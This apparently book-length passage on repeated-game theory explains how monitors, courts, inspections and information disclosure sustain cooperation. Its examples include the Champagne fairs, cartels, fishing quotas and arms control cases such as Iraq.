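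Edwards and Ogilvie deny that this system explains the success of the Champagne fairs. Most merchants there never had a community court. The Italians and Provençals began to appoint consuls only around 1245, about sixty years after they started coming to the fairs. The wardens sometimes banned a whole group of merchants, but there is no sign that they did so to enforce a commercial contract before 1260, when the fairs had flourished for eighty years.

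Even then, the ban fell on the court that had refused to help, which was not always the court of the debtor's community. In 1299, the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London.

Both accounts may be largely right, since Greif's figures come mainly from England and Florence, while Edwards and Ogilvie write about Champagne. But neither describes a monitor without power to punish. A city that takes a stranger's goods is an enforcer, even if its real aim is to make another city's court act.

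### Do shared records help strangers cooperate in the laboratory?

Laboratory experiments can test what a record does without courts. Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, placed anonymous participants in groups where lasting cooperation was possible but hard to coordinate. In one version, participants could pay to learn about the person they were dealing with. In another, they could pay to create a public record of individual conduct that everyone could read for free. These options roughly match the two costs in the law merchant model, those of asking about a stranger and reporting a cheat.

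Participants actively used both options, but their groups cooperated no more than groups without monitoring. Camera and Casari conclude that information about past conduct appears ineffective by itself when people first have to coordinate on cooperating.

This fits Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier finding that about half of experienced players start by cheating even when cooperation is an equilibrium and every move is visible. A record may show that your next partner cheated last time, but not whether he always cheats or did so only because he expected to be cheated. If you play safe and cheat him, your own record will make the next person wary of you in the same way.

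However, the experiment leaves out an important part of the law merchant's job. Participants had information about conduct, but nobody decided who had been in the wrong or awarded compensation. The result is therefore evidence against relying on information alone, and weaker evidence about records that include a verdict.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) found that some institutions for monitoring and punishment raised cooperation significantly. In most experiments, simply giving players information about their partners' reputations has also helped a great deal.

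Cooperation is less reliable when the players have to produce the information themselves. If reporting is free, most people report what their partner did, and cooperation follows. If reporting costs something, they rarely do it, and strong cooperation does not develop when only the partner's next opponent will see the report. They report more often if all future partners can see it, but still only occasionally. A victim who pays to file a report mostly protects other people, and the damages in the law merchant model give him a reason of his own to file one. But cost cannot be the only reason cooperation fails, because participants in Camera and Casari's 2018 study paid for monitoring and gained nothing from it.

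Mistakes in the records don't seem to be the trouble either. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* compared players who saw past actions perfectly, players who received noisy public signals and players who received noisy private ones. At least in this experiment, players sustained cooperation in all three cases, though with different strategies. It may be harder to help a group in which nobody expects honesty.

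### What does a punisher add?

The fair-wardens' letters give some idea of how much they relied on force. The wardens could not arrest a debtor who had left Champagne, but a creditor could ask them to write to the authorities where the debtor had gone. After at least three letters, they could threaten to close the fairs to merchants from that place. London put them off for seven years and Florence for four, and the Florentines once replied that they were too busy to deal with the matter. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban.

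The threat of lost trade was therefore slow and uncertain, even when it came from the most important market in Europe. It probably had some effect, because creditors kept paying for the letters. The cases in the archives are also likely to be the difficult ones, because a debtor who paid after the first letter would have left less paperwork.

In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer (2014) use a model to work out when courts protect traders better than gossip does. They place traders on a circle, where distance stands for any difference between them, such as location, language or skills. Traders who are close together meet more often and hear more about each other. If a trader cheats, the news may reach his next partner, who will refuse to deal with him. That risk deters him only if the gain from cheating is small compared with the business he might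 lose. A court can impose a larger penalty, but suing costs money, and judges often know less about a trade than the merchants do.

In their numerical example, a victim with a good case wins 45% of the time, and suing costs as much as an honest trade with a close neighbour earns. If he wins, he recovers his expected profit plus his loss, which together equal 1.5 times that profit. On average, he therefore recovers 0.45 × 1.5, or about 0.68, of the expected profit. Suing is worthwhile only over trades that are at least about one and a half times as profitable as a trade with a close neighbour. If a trade is less profitable than that, a cheat knows that nobody will take him to court.

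Courts tend to protect valuable trades and gossip tends to protect small ones, and there may be trades in between that neither can protect. Gossip can also help when victims are willing to sue but the court makes too many mistakes to deter cheating on its own, because the added risk of losing future partners may be enough to deter it.

Masten and Prüfer use their model to explain why state courts replaced merchants' own courts. Before 1150, the largest merchant ships carried less than 75 tons. Capacity roughly doubled around the end of the twelfth century, and by 1600 some Mediterranean ships could carry more than 1,000 tons. As transport became cheaper and safer, distant trade became more valuable. In the model, this favours state courts even if they do not improve.

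The explanation assumes that merchants' courts had relied on something like a boycott. But Masten and Prüfer found surprisingly little documentary evidence that fear of ostracism led merchants to obey those courts' rulings. They suggest that the threat may have worked so well that merchants rarely had to carry it out. This is possible, but the documents might look much the same if merchants had never made the threat.

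Their model also implies that a monitor and an enforcer can interfere with each other. Traders who hear that someone has cheated will refuse to deal with him if there is no court, but may deal with him anyway if there is a good one, because they can sue if anything goes wrong. A court that protects large deals can therefore make small ones less safe, since someone who cheats in a small deal no longer loses the large ones.

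## How accurate and how fast must a monitor be?

The judge in the law merchant model is never wrong, but a real inspector will miss some cheating and sometimes mistake an honest catch for an excessive one. We can use the earlier example of two countries that share a sea to see how such errors affect cooperation. After each season, a monitor publicly reports a violation with probability d (the detection probability) if one country cheated and with probability e (the false-alarm probability) if both were honest. We assume for now that the monitor cannot tell which country overfished.

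### What do errors cost?

If the countries overfished for ever after the first report, a false alarm would eventually end their agreement even if neither ever cheated. With e at 0.05, this would take 20 seasons on average. They can do better if each report instead triggers a public lottery, which ends the agreement for good with probability b and otherwise lets it continue. Suspending the agreement for a while after each report has the same effect, but the lottery makes the algebra easier. Wolitzky (2024, *Lectures 5–6*) solves this problem for two partners who can each work or shirk, and the method carries over to fishing.

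Let v be what the agreement is worth to a country at the start of a season. An honest country earns 1 now, and the agreement survives with probability 1 − be, so

v = 1 + δ(1 − be)v.

A country that cheats for one season earns α, but the chance of survival falls to 1 − bd. Honesty is at least as good if

α − 1 ≤ δb(d − e)v.

Here b(d − e) is the extra risk of breakdown, and δv is the future that a breakdown would destroy. Solving the first equation for v and substituting gives δb/(1 − δ) ≥ (α − 1)/(d − αe). Since b cannot be more than 1, cooperation requires

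δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (α − 1)/(d − αe).

For a perfect monitor, d = 1 and e = 0, and the formula reduces to the original condition. The formula also requires d > αe, so a report must be more than α times as likely after cheating as after an honest season. Otherwise, even very patient parties can't sustain the agreement, because false alarms reduce its value so much that a cheat has too little to lose.

The countries do best with the smallest b that still deters cheating, which makes δb(d − e)v equal to α − 1. Putting this back into the first equation gives their average payoff per season, (1 − δ)v, as

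1 − (α − 1)e/(d − e).

The table compares three monitors when α is 2.

| Monitor | d | e | Lowest δ | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The careless monitor catches half of all cheating and raises a false alarm in one honest season out of five. Very patient countries can still use its reports, but they lose two thirds of the potential gains from cooperation. If the temptation were 7, cooperation under the careful monitor would require a δ of at least 0.92 and yield a payoff of 0.65, while the careless monitor could not sustain cooperation at any δ.

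The discount factor does not appear in the formula for the payoff, so patience does not reduce the loss from false alarms. With the careful monitor, cheating gains a country 1 and makes a report 85 percentage points more likely. To deter cheating, each report must lower the country's expected payoff by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, which is a little more than the value of an honest season. False alarms cause this loss in 5% of seasons, so the average loss is about 0.06 per season. The b needed to deter cheating is smaller when countries are more patient, falling from 14% at a δ of 0.9 to 1.3% at 0.99. The agreement then lasts about eleven times as long, but its end also matters more to the countries.

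### Why do honest parties have to punish each other?

This kind of loss is central to the cartel model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). The firms agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price also moves with demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then limit output again.

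A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the price wars are right, no firm ever overproduces. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and every firm knows that weak demand is the cause. They must still fight the price war, because if they let low prices pass, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all do it.

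In this model, such price wars keep the cartel together. Economists had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some had argued that regulators could therefore leave the industry alone. Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s was an example of their model, but they called the evidence only presumptive because the statistical method might have been biased. With numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

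For the same reason, a noisy monitor is awkward for governments. After a false alarm, each country can work out that its partner was honest but still has to retaliate. Both would gain by agreeing to ignore the report and start again, but if they expect to do that every time, the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone.

### Can it help to hold reports back?

A monitor can sometimes support cooperation better by waiting to publish. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows this by comparing the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter wait for reports. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but once the rate is low, the other two changes make it harder.

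Suppose the careless monitor withholds its findings for two seasons and then publishes them together. The countries hold their lottery only if the monitor found a violation in both seasons. If they are honest, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one of them cheats in one of the seasons, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The same punishment therefore deters cheating in both seasons, and false alarms can trigger it only once every two seasons instead of every season. The countries' average payoff rises from 0.33 to about 0.66, or to about 0.78 if the monitor pools three seasons.

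This works only if the monitor keeps the first finding secret. If the countries learned after one season that it had found nothing, they would have nothing left to lose in the second, and both would cheat.

Pooling also requires the parties to be more patient. Two bad findings in a row are rare even when somebody has cheated, so the punishment that follows them has to be much larger. The lowest workable δ rises from 0.91 to about 0.96 with two seasons and 0.99 with three. For the careful monitor, pooling two seasons raises the lowest workable δ from 0.56 to 0.96 but raises the payoff by only 0.03, so pooling is rarely worth it.

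Checking more often can also backfire, depending on what the monitor looks for. Wolitzky compares monitors that occasionally find signs of cheating with monitors that occasionally find signs of honesty. In the fishing example, one inspector might look for illegal nets and another for a complete set of landing records. Both can look every day, and on most days they find nothing. An illegal net is strong evidence of cheating, so the countries can respond to it and ignore the days when the first inspector finds nothing. The second inspector's evidence of cheating is a day without complete records, and nearly every day is like that even if both countries are honest. If mutual breakdown is the only punishment, daily inspections of the second kind cannot support any cooperation, however low the interest rate. The second inspector would have to judge longer periods, over which never finding a complete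 set of records starts to suggest cheating.

### What does it help to know who cheated?

So far, each report has harmed both countries. It would be better if the cheat compensated its victim, because then the pair would lose nothing overall. But this doesn't work if the only evidence is that fish are scarce. If the first country had to pay the second whenever stocks were low, the first would have more reason to be honest, but the second would have a new reason to overfish.

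In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) require that, for any two players, cheating by one never produce the same probabilities of public signals as cheating by the other. A scarcity of fish fails this test because it is equally likely whichever country overfished. Separate estimates of each country's catch pass it, even if both are often wrong. If the signals pass the test and the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them almost any payoffs that are possible in the game and better for everyone than mutual cheating. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

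So attribution does not require proof. Wolitzky's example with payments can be adapted to fishing. Suppose the monitor reports on each country separately, again reporting a cheater with probability d and an honest country with probability e, and that any country it reports must pay the other (α − 1)/(d − e). Cheating makes the payment more likely by d − e, so it raises a country's average payments by α − 1, which cancels the gain from cheating. Honest countries sometimes pay because of false alarms, but they receive such payments just as often. Each therefore earns an average of 1, the same as with a perfect monitor.

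As with the law merchant's judgments, nobody has to collect these payments by force. If a refusal to pay ends the agreement, a country will pay as long as the value of its future cooperation, δ/(1 − δ), is at least as large as the payment. With α at 2, the payment is 1.18 under the careful monitor, which requires a δ of at least 0.54, and 3.33 under the careless one, which requires at least 0.77. Attribution helps most when the monitor is poor. With the careless monitor, it lowers the threshold for δ from 0.91 to 0.77 and triples the payoff.

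Much of this gain depends on countries being able to transfer value to each other with little loss. If half of every payment were lost on the way, as in the examples by Milgrom and colleagues, the average payoff would fall to 0.97 with the careful monitor and 0.67 with the careless one. Countries that cannot pay each other could adjust their future quotas instead, so that a country with a report against it catches less for a while and its partner catches more. For patient countries, a small adjustment spread over many seasons is enough of a deterrent and wastes very little.

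*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the theorem to companies that agree to tell each other about attacks on their computer systems. Every company benefits from what the others disclose, but disclosing its own breaches can hurt its share price and reputation, so each would rather stay quiet. Nobody can fully verify what a company has left out. The paper shows that imperfect ratings of each company's honesty can still support full disclosure if the companies are patient enough. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether real companies would respond to such ratings.

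### How much accuracy can patience replace?

The folk theorem applies to players who are as patient as necessary, so it says little about how good a monitor has to be for players with a particular δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, provide a rough exchange rate. They define a measure called detectability, which is larger the more a player's cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. If a monitor judges each country correctly with probability π, the detectability of always cheating is

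(2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)).

Detectability is about 0.17 for a monitor that is right 60% of the time and 0.04 for one that is right 55% of the time. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, players cannot do noticeably better than they would in a single period, regardless of who sees the signals. If it is much larger, and there are separate public signals about each player, patient players can cooperate under some further conditions. Halving a monitor's advantage over a coin toss therefore means that 1 − δ must be about a quarter as large. Countries that could just sustain cooperation with the 60% monitor at a δ of 0.9 would need a δ of about 0.976 with the 55% monitor.

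Patience is a much worse substitute for accuracy when the signals don't show who cheated. Wolitzky considers a shared signal with noise that follows a bell curve, where the only punishment is for everyone to stop cooperating. As the variance of the noise grows, players must become much more patient to keep any cooperation going: 1 − δ, where δ is their discount factor, has to shrink almost exponentially.

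Better monitoring can make up for impatience only to a limited extent. *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) derives a floor on the δ needed for cooperation that holds for every possible monitor, including one that gives different information to different players. If α − 1 is no larger than β, the floor is (α − 1)/α, the same as with perfect monitoring, and below it both players cheat in every period. If α − 1 is larger than β, the floor is β/α. With α at 2 and β at 1, countries with a δ below 0.5 cannot cooperate, however much they spend on inspections.

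### How late can a report arrive?

Now suppose the monitor always finds cheating and never raises a false alarm, but needs T seasons to do it. In the original game, T is 1, because a country that cheats this season faces retaliation in the next. With a longer delay, a country that has cheated once may as well keep cheating, since the report is coming anyway. It earns α for T seasons and 0 after that, which is worth α(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth 1/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore the better choice if

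δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/α.

With α at 2 and δ at 0.9, the right side is 0.5. After six seasons δ^T is 0.53, and after seven it is 0.48, so the agreement can survive a delay of six seasons but not seven. Raising δ to 0.99 extends the limit to 68 seasons. A larger temptation shortens the limit sharply. With α at 7, a country must face retaliation in the next season if its δ is 0.9, and within 15 seasons if its δ is 0.99.

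The relevant delay is the whole time from the first violation to the response, including any months the other party spends arguing about the evidence. The IAEA sets time limits for detection for a related reason. The formula also assumes that the cheat still needs its partner's cooperation when the report arrives, but it may not if cheating has given it a decisive lead.

An unpredictable monitor can deter cheating better than one with a fixed delay. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of catching a cheat each season and never raises a false alarm. The average wait is ten seasons, and with α at 2, this monitor deters cheating if δ is at least 0.91. If the wait is always exactly ten seasons, δ must be at least 0.93. Random inspections deter more because a cheat might profit for many seasons or lose everything after one, and early losses weigh more heavily than late ones.

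Some delay may arise because a monitor can publish only a little at a time. *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders* (Le Treust and Lasaulce, 2012) models an outside observer who sees every action but can choose from only a limited set of public messages each period. If the set is large enough to supply the information the players lack, the observer can compress the record of many periods into a block of messages. Once the block is complete, and not before, the players can reconstruct what everyone did almost without error. Longer blocks make errors rarer but give a cheat more time before the others find out.

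### What should a designer buy first?

If a cheat can stay hidden beyond the limit set by δ^T, the monitor's speed has to be improved first, because evidence that arrives too late will not deter anyone, however accurate it is. Once reports arrive within the limit, other improvements usually matter more than further gains in speed. The next table starts with the careless monitor and an α of 2, and makes one change at a time.

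| Change | Lowest δ | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Raise detection from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cut false alarms from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Report on each country separately, with compensation | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Require two independent inspectors to agree | 0.85 | 0.81 |

If the parties can compensate each other at low cost, attribution is the most valuable improvement to monitoring, because it removes the loss from false alarms without reducing their number. In an agreement with many members, the parties may need attribution just to know whom to punish.

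Without attribution, it makes sense to reduce false alarms before improving detection. Cutting false alarms by 10 percentage points raises the payoff slightly more than improving detection by 40. The condition for cooperation depends on d − αe, so cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point helps meet it as much as raising detection by α points. The same cut raises the payoff as much as d/e points of extra detection, which is more than α for any monitor that can sustain cooperation. Improving detection is the better choice when the monitor already raises few false alarms but the parties are too impatient to cooperate under it. If a monitor never raises a false alarm, it can miss nine cheats out of ten without lowering the payoff to patient parties.

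Designers often have to trade one kind of error for the other, for example by demanding stronger evidence before the monitor reports a violation. In the last row, two inspectors as error-prone as the original examine each season separately, and the monitor reports a violation only if both find one. Detection falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but false alarms fall from 0.2 to 0.04, and the agreement becomes easier to sustain and more valuable. These gains depend on the inspectors making their mistakes independently, so a second inspector adds nothing if both work from the same faulty satellite image.

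## When does revealing more make cooperation harder?

In the last section, a more accurate monitor was always at least as good as a less accurate one. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that this holds quite generally. If the signals in a repeated game become more informative, the players can still reach every equilibrium payoff they could reach before, and may be able to reach new ones.

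The theorem uses a definition from the statistician David Blackwell, under which one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. The careful monitor from the last section (90% detection, 5% false alarms) is therefore more informative than the careless one (50% and 20%). Countries with the careful monitor can imitate the careless one by ignoring 46% of its violation reports at random, and by acting as though it had reported a violation in a random 18% of the seasons when it reported none. Because they can always do this, they lose nothing by having the better monitor.

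This argument requires that all players see the same signals and base their conduct only on what all of them have seen. Kandori's result also covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, restate it for players who share a public lottery, and allow costs and demand to change as long as everyone can observe them. Kim and Obara (2023), in *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games*, prove a related result for very patient players whose circumstances change over time. (A monitor that pools two seasons' findings can still do better than one that publishes at once, because pooling changes when the countries learn something, not how accurate it is.)

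The argument fails when information is private. Two countries can agree to disregard part of a public report, and each will notice if the other breaks that agreement. But a country that has privately learned something useful cannot credibly promise to ignore it.

### How can information help a cheat?

Suppose two sellers each have to fill a cart with either ice cream or umbrellas before they know the weather. If one brings ice cream and the other brings umbrellas, then about half the time each is the only one selling what people want. If a forecaster accurately tells them the weather first, both bring whatever will sell and compete the price down, which leaves both worse off than they would be without the forecast.

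Sugaya and Wolitzky look for the same effect in cartels, which must keep their agreements without help from courts. More information makes cheating easier to detect and helps firms adjust their prices to demand. It also helps each firm see when and how it could cheat most profitably. Their main theorem describes a setting where only this last effect matters.

Each firm has a home market, where it can produce more cheaply than its rivals, and the firms agree to stay out of one another's markets. A firm always notices if a rival sells in its home market, and it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its own price. More detailed data about the other firms therefore doesn't help it detect cheating or set a better price. But it can use the data to work out which markets are worth invading, and at what price. The firms then have to be at least as patient as before to keep the agreement,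 and usually more patient.

In one example, ten firms produce at no cost at home and at a cost of 1 per unit abroad. If the product were free, buyers in each market would take either 3 or 4 units. Demand has a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, so a firm charges 1.55 at home after low demand and 1.95 after high demand. The markets come in pairs with opposite demand, so total sales never change and publishing them reveals nothing.

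An invader has to undercut the home firm, but in eight of the nine foreign markets it can't tell which price the home firm will charge. If it charges just under 1.55, it always wins the market and earns 1.07 on average, while if it charges just under 1.95, it wins only half the time and earns 0.93. An invader that has seen every firm's past sales can undercut the home firm's actual price in each market, and earns 1.35 on average. This raises the lowest δ that sustains the agreement from 0.79 to 0.82.

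Fishing countries could run into the same problem. To check a quota, they need to know how much each fleet caught. If the monitor also published where each fleet found its fish, it would tell a potential cheat where to send its boats.

Extra data usually also helps to catch some cheating. In a version of the model with two firms that sometimes miss an intrusion, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that a moderate amount of information works best. Perfect information is no better than none, because it makes cheating easy to detect but also lets a cheating firm wait for the ideal moment. The monitor should be less precise as demand changes more slowly, because old data remains useful to a cheating firm for longer.

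Some real cartels hid information from their own members. Producers of isostatic graphite in Italy passed a calculator around the table, and each firm secretly added its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. European makers of copper plumbing tubes at first shared each firm's figures in a spreadsheet. Later they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, though by then they were cooperating more closely. Both cartels also divided up markets or customers, as the theory predicts. But firms may simply be more willing to report their sales if rivals won't see them, and the evidence across cartels is weak and not statistically significant.

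In a Japanese-style tender, a cartel member who wants to cheat needs to know only the planned winning bid. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026), study a bidding ring that kept this bid secret from the designated losers when it feared that one of them might defect. A member who wanted to steal the contract then had to guess how low to bid. They estimate that randomising the winning bid and keeping it secret may have raised the firms' profits by about 56%.

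An intermediary can also decide what to reveal based on how much the information would tempt the parties to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model a pricing algorithm that observes market conditions and serves several competing firms. The algorithm serves the firms best by telling them the exact conditions below some threshold and, above it, only that the threshold has been passed.

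### Does it help to hide what players have already done?

In these examples, data about past conduct helps a cheat mainly because it reveals something else, such as the state of demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2018 paper shows that visibility can also hurt when demand and costs never change. Suppose one firm must sometimes charge a low price to keep a rival out of its market, and will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next period. If the rival sees the low price, it knows a high one is coming and enters. But if the rival can't see past prices, a mediator can tell the first firm to alternate between high and low prices without telling the rival which comes when. The rival then expects a high price in any given period with only a 50% chance, and stays out.

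The effect is real but seems fragile. The proof works for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, although a more complicated plan would widen that range.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, show that two moderately patient players don't need this kind of secrecy. If every player sees every action and a mediator can advise each of them in private, no other monitoring arrangement lets them reach a better combination of payoffs. The result applies if some possible outcome is good enough that neither player would disobey any recommendation when obeying leads to that outcome and disobeying leads to the worst punishment. In the fishing dilemma, this requires δ to be above D/(D + 1), where D is the larger of α − 1 and β. With α at 2 and β at 1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for cooperation with a perfect monitor. With β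 at 8, it is about 0.89.

The advice has to be private because punishing someone may also hurt the punisher. Suppose a country would lose money by boycotting a cheat's fish, and would refuse to boycott if it knew this was a punishment. The mediator can occasionally recommend unusual actions, such as a boycott, at random, even when everyone has obeyed. The other countries see what their partner did but not what the mediator told it to do, so they cannot tell whether it disobeyed. When the mediator recommends a boycott, they believe it is one of the random recommendations and follow it. If all recommendations were public, they would recognise the punishment and might refuse to carry it out.

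The bound also shows how much players lose through impatience alone. In one example, two competing firms have a discount factor δ of 0.5. Either firm could earn up to 87.5 per period while the other still earns at least what it can secure on its own, but no monitor can get a firm more than 82.5.

The theorem doesn't cover groups of three or more, or very impatient pairs. In an example with δ at 1/6, the players do better when one of them cannot see what the other has just done. But there is little reason to hide past actions from a patient pair in a stable setting, as long as a mediator can keep its advice private.

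### When does a report harm the accuser?

A government sometimes has better evidence of a violation than any monitor, but publishing that evidence reveals how the government got it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this often keeps governments quiet about violations they would like to expose. If a government publishes a phone intercept, the target learns that it needs to change its communications. A satellite photograph shows the target which site to conceal, and publishing an informant's report may get the informant imprisoned or killed.

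Disclosing intelligence can make it harder to collect more. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States released photographs of Soviet missiles, which helped to win support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But according to Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, the director of the CIA wrote in March 1963 that the disclosures had damaged America's ability to collect intelligence. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to respond, but they kept the information secret.

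If a government publishes an accusation without the sensitive details, other countries have reason to doubt it, because the government usually has a stake in the dispute. It could instead show the evidence to a few close allies, but those may not be the countries it needs to persuade. At the IAEA, for example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

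Carnegie and Carson think an international body can solve this problem by acting as a "bank vault". A government gives it evidence in confidence, its experts check the evidence, and the body publishes only its conclusion. The other members then learn about the violation but not how the accuser discovered it. The body needs secure ways to handle secrets and a reputation for unbiased technical work.

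An organisation that receives secret evidence doesn't need perfect security. One official said that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to have access to some of his organisation's systems. Sharing evidence with the organisation still kept it secret from most governments and did less damage than publishing it. A government will share evidence if it gains more from exposing the violation than it loses by sharing, so the most sensitive evidence may stay hidden.

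In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson describe a different danger, which applies even if the evidence has no sensitive source. News of violations can make other states believe that cheating is common and threatens them, and they may then become less willing to comply. Carnegie and Carson argue that enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively, and they examine this argument in the case of nuclear weapons.

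The fishing game shows how this might happen. A country needs more patience to cooperate if it suspects that its partner will always cheat. With α at 2 and β at 1, a country that thinks its partner is 75% likely to be honest will cooperate if its δ is at least 0.57. If publicity about violations elsewhere lowers that estimate to 25%, the threshold rises to 0.80, so a country with a δ of 0.7 would no longer cooperate.

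But a state that expects the monitor to hide violations has less reason to comply, and if members later discover that the monitor concealed cheating, they have less reason to believe its favourable reports. Occasional silence might preserve confidence for a while, but a general policy of silence would remove the threat of exposure that made the monitor useful.

### Why might an honest state refuse inspections?

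Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also discover where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. A country may have to reveal so much to prove its compliance that its rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

Their model has two states in a long dispute over something worth 1 per period. State A proposes how to divide it, and State B accepts or rejects the offer. B may also secretly try to build new weapons. An attempt reduces B's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone sees the new weapons immediately. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability d. A can respond to B's arming, or to the fear of it, with war, sanctions or an arms race.

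B can stay closed to monitoring, leaving A to rely on its own spies and satellites, or it can open up by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting information. Openness raises d, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

The first possibility is a deal in which B stays closed. A offers B a larger share of the disputed benefits, and B agrees not to arm. Let S be the total value that the two states save by avoiding conflict and arming, W the value to B of a conflict once it has the new weapons, and P what B gets if A catches and punishes it. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 states that a closed deal is possible if and only if

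δ[λ + d(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k.

The right side is B's expected gain from trying to arm, minus the cost of the attempt. On the left, λ + d(1 − λ) is the chance that the attempt becomes known, either because it succeeds or because it fails and A detects it. B then loses its reward for compliance, which can be worth as much as S. The deal works if this expected loss is at least as large as the expected net gain.

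To illustrate the condition, suppose δ is 0.9, so that the whole dispute is worth 10. An immediate war would leave A with 5.5 and B with 4, so S is 0.5. New weapons would raise B's value from a conflict to 8, and each attempt to build them costs 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, A must be able to detect at least 28% of failed attempts. If the chance is 15%, A must detect at least 71%. A state that can arm faster therefore needs much closer monitoring. The condition is easier to meet when cheating would shift the balance of power less, so a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

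Suppose A's own intelligence cannot detect enough. If inspections affected only detection, B could always open up enough to make a deal possible, however tempting it was to arm. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal, and it would save both the cost of arms or war. Mistrust and the fear of secret cheating therefore cannot by themselves explain why countries fail to agree.

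But inspections may also help A win a war. An open deal must therefore also give A at least what it would get by attacking with what it has learned, and B at least what it would get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. In the example with a 15% chance of success, this is possible only if inspections raise A's value from war to no more than about 5.62. Suppose B admits inspectors who would catch 80% of failed attempts. The deal still works if what they see raises A's value from war from 5.5 to 5.6 and lowers B's by the same amount, but it fails if A's value rises to 5.7.

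State A must see enough of state B to be confident that B is complying. But if A learns too much, B cannot be confident of A's restraint. Some deals fail at every level of openness because A needs to see more than B can safely reveal.

Inspections pose a greater security risk when the banned activity takes place near other secrets. The plants that produce material for nuclear weapons are usually few and large, and production is slow. Turning the material into a weapon takes less space and time, and a state could do it at many military bases. A ban on that work would require inspectors to visit more sites with more secrets. The risk is also greater in a country that publishes little about itself, because inspectors have more to discover there.

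A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence that it possesses banned weapons. In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, a state without a deal would stay closed even if its rival already knew it was trying to arm. The state would gain nothing by hiding the attempt, but it would not want to reveal how its rival could best defeat it.

### Has this trade-off prevented real agreements?

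Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's three cases. It had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so the United States doubted it could detect new work without inspections. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It also obstructed UN inspectors, which many American officials took as evidence that it was still hiding weapons.

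Much of the obstruction concerned places where inspectors could have learned how to remove Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In recordings that American forces later captured, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

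Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections and avoided the 2003 war with the United States. The claim about inspections is more convincing than the claim about the war. Inspections would have had to continue indefinitely, because Iraq intended to restart its programmes. The conclusion also assumes that Washington wanted to overthrow Saddam mainly because of his weapons.

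Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could provide enough information to check compliance. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Limits on air and land forces would have required inspections like those the Allies had imposed on Germany.

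France wanted such inspections, but Britain feared that they would reveal how few supplies it had. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that some stocks were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Revealing the shortages even to a friendly country like France would have been damaging, because it might have shown the French that Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany was worth little.

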